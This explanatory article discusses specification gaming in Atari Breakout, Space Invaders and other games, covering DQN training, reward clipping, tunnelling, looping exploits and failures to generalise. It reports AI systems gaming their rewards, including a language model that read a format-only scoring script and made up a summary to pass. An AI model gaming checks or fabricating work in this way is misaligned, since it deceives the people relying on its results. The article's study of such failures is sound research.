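# Specification gaming in Atari Breakout and Space Invaders, and what it shows about designing rewards

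## What is specification gaming, and how does reward drive an Atari agent?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated objective of a task without achieving what the person who set the task wanted. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. If the stated objective were to lose as few balls as possible, the player could meet it by never launching the ball, but would never score a point.

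The example matters because of how reinforcement learning works. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and the reward is usually something easy to measure that stands in for something harder to write down. Breakout and Space Invaders, another Atari game of the same era, are good places to see when that substitution works, since the rules are short and the score is on the screen. (Researchers wrote the idle Breakout player by hand, to test a reward function fitted to human judgements. It did not come out of an agent's training.)

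### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. The standard formal picture, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out for Atari games, is a Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of *states*. A state is the whole situation at one moment. In Breakout that means the position of the paddle, the position and direction of the ball, the bricks still standing and the lives left.
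- $\mathcal{A}$, the set of *actions*. Breakout needs only four: do nothing, fire, right and left.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r(s, a, s')$, the *reward function*, which gives the agent a number at each step.

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions: for each state, a probability for every available action. A policy can be as crude as the no-op policy, which chooses "do nothing" whatever is on the screen. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, here one game. The *return* from step $t$ onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

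$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 every reward in the episode counts equally. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a brick that breaks 100 decisions from now is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of a brick that breaks at once. At twelve decisions a second, that is a delay of a little over eight seconds. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends, which is possible in a game that can sit idle forever.

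Researchers grade Atari agents on the undiscounted score but usually train them to maximise the discounted return. Machado and colleagues justify this difference by observing that agents trained on the discounted return generally end up with better scores, and that discounting discourages them from putting off scoring.

How does a reward change what the agent does? Many Atari agents learn an *action-value function* $q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its policy. After each step the program compares the estimate with what has just happened. In DQN (the Deep Q-Network, the 2015 system that first reached human-level play in a large share of Atari games), the error is roughly

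$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} q(S_{t+1}, a) - q(S_t, A_t)$$

and the program adjusts $q$ to shrink it. (DQN takes the middle term from a second, slower-changing copy of the network, for stability.)

When a Breakout ball breaks a brick, the agent receives a reward and raises its value estimate for the moment just before the break. Later, the moment before that one leads to a state with a higher estimate, so its own estimate rises too. Over many games, the value spreads backwards along the ball's path to the point where the paddle hit the ball. The agent learns to prefer moving the paddle under a falling ball, although that movement earns no reward by itself.

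The formula has no term for what the designer wants, so the designer can convey it to the agent only through $R$ or the design of the environment.

### The two games

A Breakout player gets five balls, according to Atari's instructions. Pressing the red button serves a ball, and turning the controller moves the paddle. If a ball gets past the paddle, it is lost, and the player must press the button again to serve the next one. Red and orange bricks are worth 7 points, yellow and green ones 4, and aqua and blue ones 1. Clearing the first wall brings up a second, and a player who clears both gets the maximum score of 864. Losing a ball doesn't lower the score; it only ends the chance to break more bricks with that ball.

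Once the ball is moving, surviving and scoring both depend on getting the paddle to the right place in time. The difference between them is clearest before the serve, when an agent can survive indefinitely without scoring. The version of the game that researchers use stays frozen until the agent presses FIRE. According to *Breakout*, a page in the current guide to the software hosted by the Farama Foundation, if the agent holds the do-nothing action, the game idles, "giving no reward and never ending". The agent must also serve again after every lost life.

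In Space Invaders the player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which shoot back as they descend. Shields above the cannon give some cover. The player earns points for hitting aliens, and Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* says that those in the back rows are worth more. The game ends when the player has no lives left or the aliens reach the earth. According to the cartridge manual, in the copy at Arcade History's *Space Invaders [Model CX2632]*, the player is out of lives after three enemy hits.

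Space Invaders is a rather different test from Breakout because the aliens can end the game by reaching the bottom of the screen. A cannon under a shield may be safe for a while, but a player who never fires is certain to lose because the aliens keep advancing. The player has to shoot to survive, and shooting also scores points. The player also can't avoid the aliens by staying on a frozen opening screen. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games that wait for a button press, including Breakout and Tennis but not Space Invaders.

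### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers run both games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*). ALE gives the agent the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames per second of play, and sends the agent's choice of 18 joystick actions to the game. Agents commonly receive several recent frames at once, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. ALE also tracks the score and whether the game is over. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. In Breakout, for example, the reward is 4 when a yellow brick breaks and 0 while the ball is in the air.

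Bellemare and colleagues had a good reason to use the score. They wanted to test general competence, meaning whether one learning method could cope with dozens of different games without a specialist tailoring it to each. Atari games suited this purpose because outsiders had made them, so researchers could not, even by accident, design tests that favored their own methods. Because the games came with scores, though, nobody in the laboratory had to ask whether each game's score measured good play. The games' makers wrote the scoring rules for people, who tend to start a game like Breakout already wanting to clear the wall.

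Atari agents often train on a modified version of the score. Scores differ enormously in size from game to game, so DQN keeps only the sign of each reward, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. A 7-point brick in Breakout then earns the same reward as a 1-point brick, and a Space Invaders agent gets no extra reward for hitting the higher-scoring back rows. This seems harmless in these two games, because the agent still gains by hitting things, but it does change the objective in order to make training easier.

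Researchers must also decide when an episode ends. In the first ALE experiments, it ended when the game did. An agent then gets no immediate signal when it loses a life, and Machado and colleagues observe that this often makes it hard to learn what a life is worth. DQN's designers ended training episodes at each lost life, so that a missed ball in Breakout cut off all further reward. Later work found that this could make agents play worse, and Machado and colleagues recommend using the game-over signal alone. A few games may never reach a game-over signal. Bellemare and colleagues gave the ALE an optional time limit because an agent could keep a game of Tennis going indefinitely by never serving, and they stopped every game in their own experiments after five minutes of play.

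### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone can write it down, and the *proxy reward* is the measurable reward that takes its place. In Atari research, the game score is a proxy reward for playing well. Using a proxy reward can lead to a failure called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defined it in *Specification gaming* as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

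Krakovna and colleagues' leading example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Flipping the red block over also raises its bottom face, and is easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one, so the arm learned to flip it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out a condition like these.

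*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. An agent that trains on Breakout's score and never serves the ball is not gaming the specification, because it scores zero. If the same agent were rewarded for time alive, never serving would meet both conditions.

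Many authors use "reward hacking" for what Krakovna and colleagues call "specification gaming". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, treats the terms as synonyms and divides the cases into two kinds. In some, the reward is flawed. In others, the reward is reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The paper adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task jointly. For example, a designer could fix Breakout's frozen opening screen either by penalising idling, which changes the reward, or by wrapping the game in a little code that presses FIRE for the agent, which changes the environment. Many researchers use the wrapper.

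Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation, including one that a finished model meets in use. Their own experiments concern finished models. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from 2025, had to summarise a set of articles and found one of the files empty. It read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in that format. The model was receiving no training reward, so this is specification gaming but not reward hacking in the narrow sense. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the two terms, then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. These differences matter little for Atari, because researchers train and grade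 an agent on nearly the same number.

### When a loophole counts as success

Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Researchers developing learning algorithms use Atari games as a benchmark to test whether an algorithm can reach a high value of whatever objective it is given. For that purpose, a loophole is as good as any other route, and finding one is even a sign of a capable algorithm. For someone who wants Lego blocks stacked, an agent that earns reward without stacking them has failed. Building an agent that does what people want therefore takes good reward design as well as good algorithm design, and improving the algorithm does not produce a well-designed reward.

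With the reward held fixed, a better learning algorithm can even produce a worse outcome. A weak algorithm may never discover an intricate exploit and may settle on something closer to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that people's ability to specify tasks has to keep up with agents' ability to find novel solutions.

Strange behavior is not a reliable sign of specification gaming. In 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo broke with what Go players learn from childhood on move 37. David Silver of DeepMind, whose recollection Dharna and colleagues reprint, says that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant. It was as unforeseen as the flipped block, but it helped AlphaGo win at Go, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna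 and colleagues place the two solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell one end from the other.

The distinction between testing an algorithm and getting a task done is also blurry, even for Atari. The original console had no source of randomness, so in the early ALE each game started in the same state and the same button presses always produced the same result. An agent could reach a high score by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. This would count as a success if only the given objective mattered, but Machado and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could make good decisions in a variety of situations. They added *sticky actions* to the ALE, which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one (a quarter of the time, in the current default). This disrupts a memorised sequence. The intended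 objective was general competence, and the people running the benchmark changed the task once they saw that an agent could score well without it.

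## Do agents rewarded with the game score play Breakout and Space Invaders as intended?

Agents rewarded with the game score mostly play Breakout and Space Invaders as intended. Agents have exploited the score in some other Atari games, but in these two the usual way to raise it is to play well, by keeping the ball in play and breaking bricks in Breakout, or dodging and shooting aliens in Space Invaders. However, researchers usually train agents on an altered version of the score, and an agent can score very highly after learning something narrower than the game.

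### The deep Q-network results

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN and tested it on seven games, including Breakout and Space Invaders. The agent received the screen, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of available actions. It had no description of a ball or an alien. DQN used the same network and settings for every game, except that it chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders and on every fourth frame in the others. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and the agent could not see them at four-frame intervals.

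In Breakout, DQN averaged 168 points, against 31 for an expert human player who had practised for about two hours. But in Space Invaders it averaged 581, against 3,690 for the human. Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's lower score in Space Invaders to the game needing a strategy that extends over a longer stretch of play.

A larger study in 2015 covered 49 games and trained for 200 million frames instead of 10 million. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints its scores, which appear below beside the 2013 scores.

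| Game and year | Random play | Human | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 2013 | 1.2 | 31 | 168 |
| Breakout, 2015 | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 |
| Space Invaders, 2013 | 179 | 3,690 | 581 |
| Space Invaders, 2015 | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 |

To compare games, the 2015 study placed each score on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human player 100 per cent:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

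DQN reached 1,327 per cent in Breakout and 121.5 per cent in Space Invaders. The study called anything above 75 per cent human-level.

DQN was far better than people at Breakout and roughly comparable to some people at Space Invaders. The Breakout result holds whichever human baseline is used, but the Space Invaders result depends on the baseline, because the human player of 2015 scored less than half as much as the human player of 2013. If the 2013 player had set the standard, DQN's 1,976 points in Space Invaders would have come to about 52 per cent. The 2021 reimplementation of DQN scored only 1,124 points in Space Invaders, or 65 per cent on the 2015 scale, while its Breakout score of 373 was close to the original.

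In 2013, one evolutionary method beat DQN at Space Invaders, scoring 1,145 against 1,075 in DQN's best single game. It relied heavily on finding a fixed sequence of moves, a kind of memorised play that sticky actions later made harder. DQN couldn't rely on such a sequence because it took a random action one time in twenty during the evaluation.

Later agents scored much higher. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) surveys Breakout results and lists scores of 837 to 864 for R2D2, a 2019 successor to DQN, and 790 for Agent57, a 2020 system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents had by then become superhuman in every Atari game of the standard set. In Space Invaders, a standard network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that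 adjusts the policy directly) averaged 3,867 points in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019), and one of the paper's modified networks averaged 11,206. Both standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In its most famous play, DQN learned to tunnel through one end of Breakout's brick wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's own account of the work, describes this tunneling and calls such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted".

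The strategy works like this:

1. The agent sends the ball at one side of the wall again and again. Each brick that breaks on the way earns a reward, so the agent gives up little by digging.
2. Once a column is clear, the ball can fly through the gap into the space between the wall and the ceiling.
3. There it bounces back and forth between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking bricks in quick succession without the paddle touching it.
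4. Eventually the ball drops back through a gap, and the agent has to catch it again.

Breaking bricks from below is slower and riskier than tunneling, because the ball comes back down after nearly every brick and the agent must return it before it can break another. While the ball is above the wall, the agent can't miss it. The tunnel has a drawback, though. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* that the upper bricks send the ball off faster, which makes it harder to catch when it returns.

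Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, add that discounting makes the tunnel even more attractive, because it brings rewards forward. Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose the agent is going to break ten bricks, each worth a reward of 1. From below it breaks one every 30 decisions, and from behind the wall one every 5. Without discounting, both routes are worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 they are worth

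$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.99^{30k} \approx 2.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.99^{5k} \approx 7.7$$

The agent therefore has a strong reason to get behind the wall soon, even before the lower risk enters the calculation.

Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of a trained DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those with similar activity lay close together. One group of states covered the digging of a tunnel on the left. Once play entered that group, it didn't leave until the tunnel was open. The network's value estimate rose as fewer bricks remained in the column and peaked when the ball could get through. Value learning should produce this pattern if the rewards behind the wall raise the estimates for the steps that lead there.

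Whether a strategy counts as specification gaming depends on whether it achieves the intended outcome, however odd it looks. The tunnel in Breakout is surprising and earns a high reward, but it clears the bricks and keeps the ball in play, which is what someone who wants the game played well wants. It therefore gives no reason to rewrite the scoring rules. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block also found an easier route to a high reward, but it left the block unstacked.

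(The surprise can also wear off. By 2025, when Kuang and colleagues had a language model write and revise a Breakout-playing program, they put tunnelling into the starting design as a helpful hint. The program scored 353.)

### How the training reward differs from the score

DQN played for the score only loosely, because it trained on the sign of each reward and not its size, a technique now called *reward clipping*. The size of a reward affects the size of the error, which determines how far the program adjusts the network. Clipping therefore let Mnih and colleagues use one learning rate for all seven games. They acknowledged that it could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

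In Breakout, the most valuable bricks are at the back of the wall, so a player who tunnels behind it reaches them sooner. Researchers evaluated DQN by the points it scored, but clipping removed the differences in brick value from the rewards used to train it. The tunnel was therefore attractive in training only for its speed and safety.

In Space Invaders, clipping gives every hit the same reward, so the agent learns to hit as many things as possible, as soon as possible, rather than to score as many points as possible. Suppose that a player has time for either four shots at nearby aliens worth 5 points each or two harder shots at aliens in the back worth 30 each. The harder shots earn more points (60 rather than 20) but less clipped reward (2 rather than 4). The difference is smaller over a whole wave, because a player who survives has to shoot every alien eventually, and clipping mainly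 changes the best order to shoot them in. That order still affects the score if the agent loses its last life halfway through a wave, because it misses the points for the aliens that remain.

Zahavy and colleagues saw a distortion of this kind in Pacman, although they did not examine Space Invaders. In Pacman, a bonus box is worth 100 points and an ordinary pellet is worth 1. Clipping makes them worth the same, and the trained network gave lower values to states in which the box was on the screen. In Seaquest, a submarine game, clipping also shrank the bonus for rescuing a full load of six divers. The agent shot enemies but never collected more than two divers, probably partly because the bonus comes after a long delay. In both games, the agent learned from a reward that the researchers had changed and did not exploit a flaw in the score.

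The 2015 researchers ended a training episode at every lost life, which also changed the objective. When an episode ends, DQN's update drops the term for future value, $\gamma \max_{a} q(S_{t+1}, a)$, and uses only the reward just received. A Breakout player who misses the first of five balls has four left and loses little more than the time it takes to serve again. But the agent learns as though the miss had ended all future reward, so it has reason to be more careful with an early ball than maximizing the score requires. The same applies to the first hit on the cannon in Space Invaders.

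Breakout itself limits the score to 864 points, because no bricks remain once a player has cleared both walls. After that, the score no longer distinguishes between very good players. An agent that returns the ball perfectly for another hour gets the same score as one that drops it at once.

To test how much the 864-point limit mattered, Nikulin and colleagues patched the game. Whenever the score reached 864, their program changed it in memory to 432, the value of a single wall, and a new wall appeared. Average scores rose in every case, but by less than 8 per cent. Their standard network's average, for instance, rose from 618 to 652. Most of its games evidently ended before reaching the limit. The limit matters much more for an agent like R2D2, which scores up to 864.

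DQN averaged 401 points in Breakout, less than one full wall is worth, although Google Research writes that strategies like the tunnel let it achieve "the maximum attainable score". Zahavy and colleagues, who put the maximum at 896, asked why the best agents of the time stalled at about 450, soon after the second wall appears. The second wall looks just like the first, except for the score shown at the top of the screen. They found that the pixels showing the score influenced DQN's value estimates, and suspected that its play had come to depend on them. If so, the agent was failing on a wall it had already learned to clear because the displayed score had changed, even though the display has no effect on the ball.

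### What the high-scoring agents had learned

An agent that digs a tunnel in Breakout may not understand what tunnels are for. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to check, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher stop play, rearrange the bricks or the ball, and let the agent continue. Foley and colleagues trained two Breakout agents with PPO. The one trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points, and the one trained for 50 million averaged 777, so the second was getting most of the way through both walls.

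For the tunnel test, Foley and colleagues gave each agent a wall with one column cleared except for a single brick, and timed how long the agent took to break it. They ran 30 trials for each brick position. An agent that looked for tunnels should have broken the brick quickly wherever the gap was, but neither agent did. The median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. Whatever the wall looked like, the less trained agent kept sending the ball to the right-hand side, and the other kept sending it to the centre column. Each agent was good at making one particular tunnel, and Foley and colleagues rejected the idea that the agents were seeking out tunnels.

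A second test left only one brick standing. Again the agents took about 20 steps to hit it in some positions and 400 in others, with no obvious pattern. They did much better when the ball started at an unfamiliar angle. The longer-trained agent could often recover and play on, so its paddle control adapted to new situations better than its aim did.

These results come from two PPO agents in a rebuilt game, so they don't prove that DQN's tunnelling was equally rigid. But Nikulin and colleagues reached a similar guess by a different method. Their networks produced maps of the parts of the screen that influenced each decision, and in one design the maps kept highlighting the damaged part of the wall after the ball had moved elsewhere. They suggested that the agent had no general concept of a tunnel and just kept hitting where it had already hit. That habit would still dig a tunnel in the standard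 game.

The agents also got stuck. Zahavy and colleagues found that when only a few bricks were left, DQN could keep sending the ball along the same path without hitting any of them. Similarly, Foley and colleagues' longer-trained agent sometimes kept the ball moving straight up and down the middle of the screen, hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle each time.

An agent in such a loop has failed to find a better policy under the score, since breaking the last brick would bring a reward and a new wall. Like the idle player who never serves, it stays alive and earns nothing, but its incentives are different. Ending episodes at each lost life may make this worse for DQN, because leaving a safe path risks an outcome that the training treats as final, though even then the loop itself earns no reward.

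### Changed games and the failure to generalise

The most systematic tests of this kind come from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a set of Atari games altered by overwriting their memory while they run. One version of Space Invaders removes the shields, which normally stop missiles from both sides. A PPO agent trained on the ordinary game averaged 724 points with the shields and 496 without them, while random play scored 109.

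When Delfosse and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on the shieldless game from the start, it averaged 1,181, more than the first agent scored in the original game. This shows that a good policy for the altered game existed and that the same learning algorithm could find it, so the first agent probably didn't do worse without shields simply because the game was harder. Human players' average also rose, from 640 to 726, but this is weaker evidence because each average may rest on as few as three people, and their scores varied widely.

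The results for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong need more caution. Removing the dangers from these games reduced the PPO agent's score to zero, but agents trained on the modified versions also scored zero, so the difficulty may be in discovering any reward at all.

Blüml and colleagues extended the collection to more than 224 variations and tested a wider range of agents, each trained for 200 million frames. One of their changes to Space Invaders moves the shields one to three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice. Across 17 games, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score on the altered versions. They also recruited 128 people online, let each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, and then tested them on the original and a variation. They concluded that people adapt far better than the agents. The paper's title is harsher than its results, since one agent, IMPALA,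 still averaged above the expert human level on the altered games. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which break up memorised button sequences, but this was evidently not enough to produce general skill.

An agent can score well at Pong and still have learned the wrong thing. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good clue to where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues froze the opponent after each of its returns, which left the ball in plain view and made the opponent, if anything, easier to beat. But the PPO agent had been relying on the opponent's paddle, and its average fell from 16 points ahead to almost 13 behind.

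These agents failed to *generalise*, meaning that their skill did not carry over to situations that differed from those in training. This is different from specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want. In Space Invaders without shields, the agent earns a low reward under the same scoring rules it trained on. Aliens are worth the same number of points, and the designer still wants the agent to shoot them. The retrained agent's play would have earned more reward than the original agent's, as the designer would want.

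The two kinds of failure are easiest to confuse when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game that Delfosse and colleagues use as an example, agents were rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level instead. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It happens when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so the reward, though correct, does not favour either one. The difference is visible only when someone separates the coin from the end of the level.

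Leaving variety out of the training games could also be called a specification mistake, since the designer chose those games as well as the reward. Dharna and colleagues' remark that reward and environment jointly specify a task supports this view. And if the agent will only ever play the standard game, Foley and colleagues see nothing wrong with fitting it closely to that game. The terms are still worth keeping apart because the problems need different fixes. A designer whose reward favours the wrong behaviour has to change the reward, and more training on it may only make things worse. The Space Invaders agent needed practice without shields, and it could learn from the ordinary score.

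## Why can the score be exploited in some Atari games and not in others?

An agent can exploit a game's score when it can collect the same points repeatedly without progressing, or when a bug awards unintended points. Agents have few such chances in Breakout and Space Invaders because almost all the points come from clearing the screen. Most known exploits fit this explanation, but some have other causes. Whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on what the researchers wanted the agent to do.

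### CoastRunners

The best-known score exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and put the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games.

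This assumption was reasonable because a boat that follows the course passes the targets, so among players who are trying to finish, a higher score should mean better racing. Points had also worked as a reward in Neon Racer, another racing game. Clark's *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* describes an OpenAI agent that learned to play it by hitting red cars for points and avoiding purple ones. The agent reached top scores and learned to use the speed boost strategically.

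In CoastRunners, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

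The exploit depended on both the scoring rule and the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for items along a path is a sensible way to get it to follow the path, unless the items respawn. They doubt that the agent would have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon.

Dharna and colleagues also call CoastRunners an Atari game, which is a mistake. The image description in OpenAI's post calls it a web game. OpenAI ran it in Universe, software that lets an agent play by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) lists the Atari 2600 games separately from the web games and mentions experiments on "several racing Flash games". The lesson about rewards still holds because the agent trained on the game's score, but CoastRunners isn't evidence that agents exploit the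 scores of Atari games.

### Small rewards in a loop

There is good evidence of loops in Atari games too. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow (a successor to DQN) and an improved version of Rainbow on 61 games. In some games, the agent quickly found a loop that kept giving a small reward and repeated it for the rest of training.

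One of these games was Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. Toromanoff and colleagues found very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, the Bank Heist agent did not get a good score. It was stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that does better than any slight variation of it but worse than some quite different policy. To escape, the agent would have had to give up its steady supply of points for long enough to find a better policy.

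Discounting can make such a loop attractive even to an agent that knows about the alternative. Suppose that a loop pays 1 every 20 decisions. Leaving it means 300 decisions without any reward, after which the agent can earn 1 every 5 decisions. In a long game, leaving brings in almost four times as many points. But with a discount factor of 0.99, staying and leaving are worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{20k} \approx 4.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{300}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{5k} \approx 0.95$$

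so the agent should stay. These numbers are invented, and Toromanoff and colleagues do not list discounting among their explanations. They do show that a policy can be poor by the game's score and still be the best one for the return that the agent trains on.

To guard against stuck agents, Toromanoff and colleagues ended any game after five minutes without a reward. The rule couldn't stop these loops, because an agent that earns a little every few seconds never triggers it.

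*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the Bank Heist loop in more detail, in an experiment on curiosity. The agent was rewarded for encountering things it could not predict, not for its score. Because the banks move to random places every time the car leaves one maze and enters another, the agent could keep earning reward by driving in and out of mazes. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the score as a side effect.

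The researchers measured how much of the maze the car crossed in each game. Coverage fell sharply as the score rose, so the score was a bad measure of exploration. The researchers call the score high, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues call it poor, presumably because a score can be high for an agent that isn't trying to score but still far below that of a good player. The researchers believe score and coverage correlate well in Space Invaders.

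In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues report that agents learn to punch monkeys instead. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They suspect that reward clipping made this worse by hiding any larger reward for a new level. One remedy is to reward the mother's progress towards the joey, and Delfosse and colleagues reproduced earlier results with such a reward.

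### Deliberate deaths and a bug

The highest-scoring Atari exploit is in Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an *evolution strategy*, a method that compares whole games rather than learning from each reward as it arrives. In every round, the program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, let each one play, and combined the 50 best scorers into the next network. The researchers didn't clip the score or end the game when the agent lost a life.

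One of the resulting agents collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the trick. DQN ended a training episode at each lost life. An agent trained that way would have had little reason to learn this trick, because the points and the new life would have come after the episode ended.

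Another agent completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. Instead of advancing to the next round, the game made the platforms blink and gave the agent close to a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score, so hardly any of its games scored near its average of 263,242 points.

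*Trial without Error* (2017) reports that agents playing Road Runner learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents in the same game typically reach superhuman scores with an exploit very unlike human play.

### Where the points come from

These games differ from Breakout in whether a player can earn the same points twice. In Breakout, every brick pays once. Until the agent clears the first wall,

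$$\text{score} = 432 - \text{value of the bricks still standing}$$

In Breakout, new bricks appear only after the agent has cleared the old ones, so it can't gain points by repeatedly restoring and breaking the same part of the wall. Digging a tunnel helps the agent clear the wall faster, but it still has to clear it.

In Space Invaders, the score also tracks the game's main objective, but less closely than in Breakout. The agent can score from each alien only once, and a new wave arrives only when it has shot the last alien of the old one. But a mother ship crosses the top of the screen from time to time, and hitting it earns extra points however many aliens remain. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that their best Space Invaders agent hit it every time. They give this as an example of how unclipped rewards draw agents to behaviour that earns large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the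 game's main objective.

An agent could in principle leave a few aliens alive and wait for mother ships, but the aliens' descent limits how long it can do this. CoastRunners has no similar limit on how long an agent can circle in the lagoon.

| Game | Main sources of points | Can the agent earn them again without progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | No |
| Space Invaders | Aliens, mother ship | Only the mother ship, until the aliens land |
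| CoastRunners | Targets | Yes, they reappear |
| Bank Heist | Banks | Yes, by changing maze |
| Q\*bert | Cubes, enemies | Yes, by trading lives for enemies |
| Road Runner | Birdseed, the Coyote | Yes, by dying to repeat part of a level |

The Atari game Alien supports the same explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. This strategy stopped working because the agent could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

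The same thing can happen when researchers write the reward themselves. In a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, they rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, which regenerate on one type of enemy. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units.

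*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more general reason why such loops arise, which is that an agent can get reward repeatedly for a step towards the goal but only once for reaching it. In the paper's Montezuma's Revenge experiment, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level and ends the game. An agent can return to the top of the ladder as often as it likes, and one whose learned reward favoured promising positions stayed there indefinitely. That reward was not the game score, but the problem is the same.

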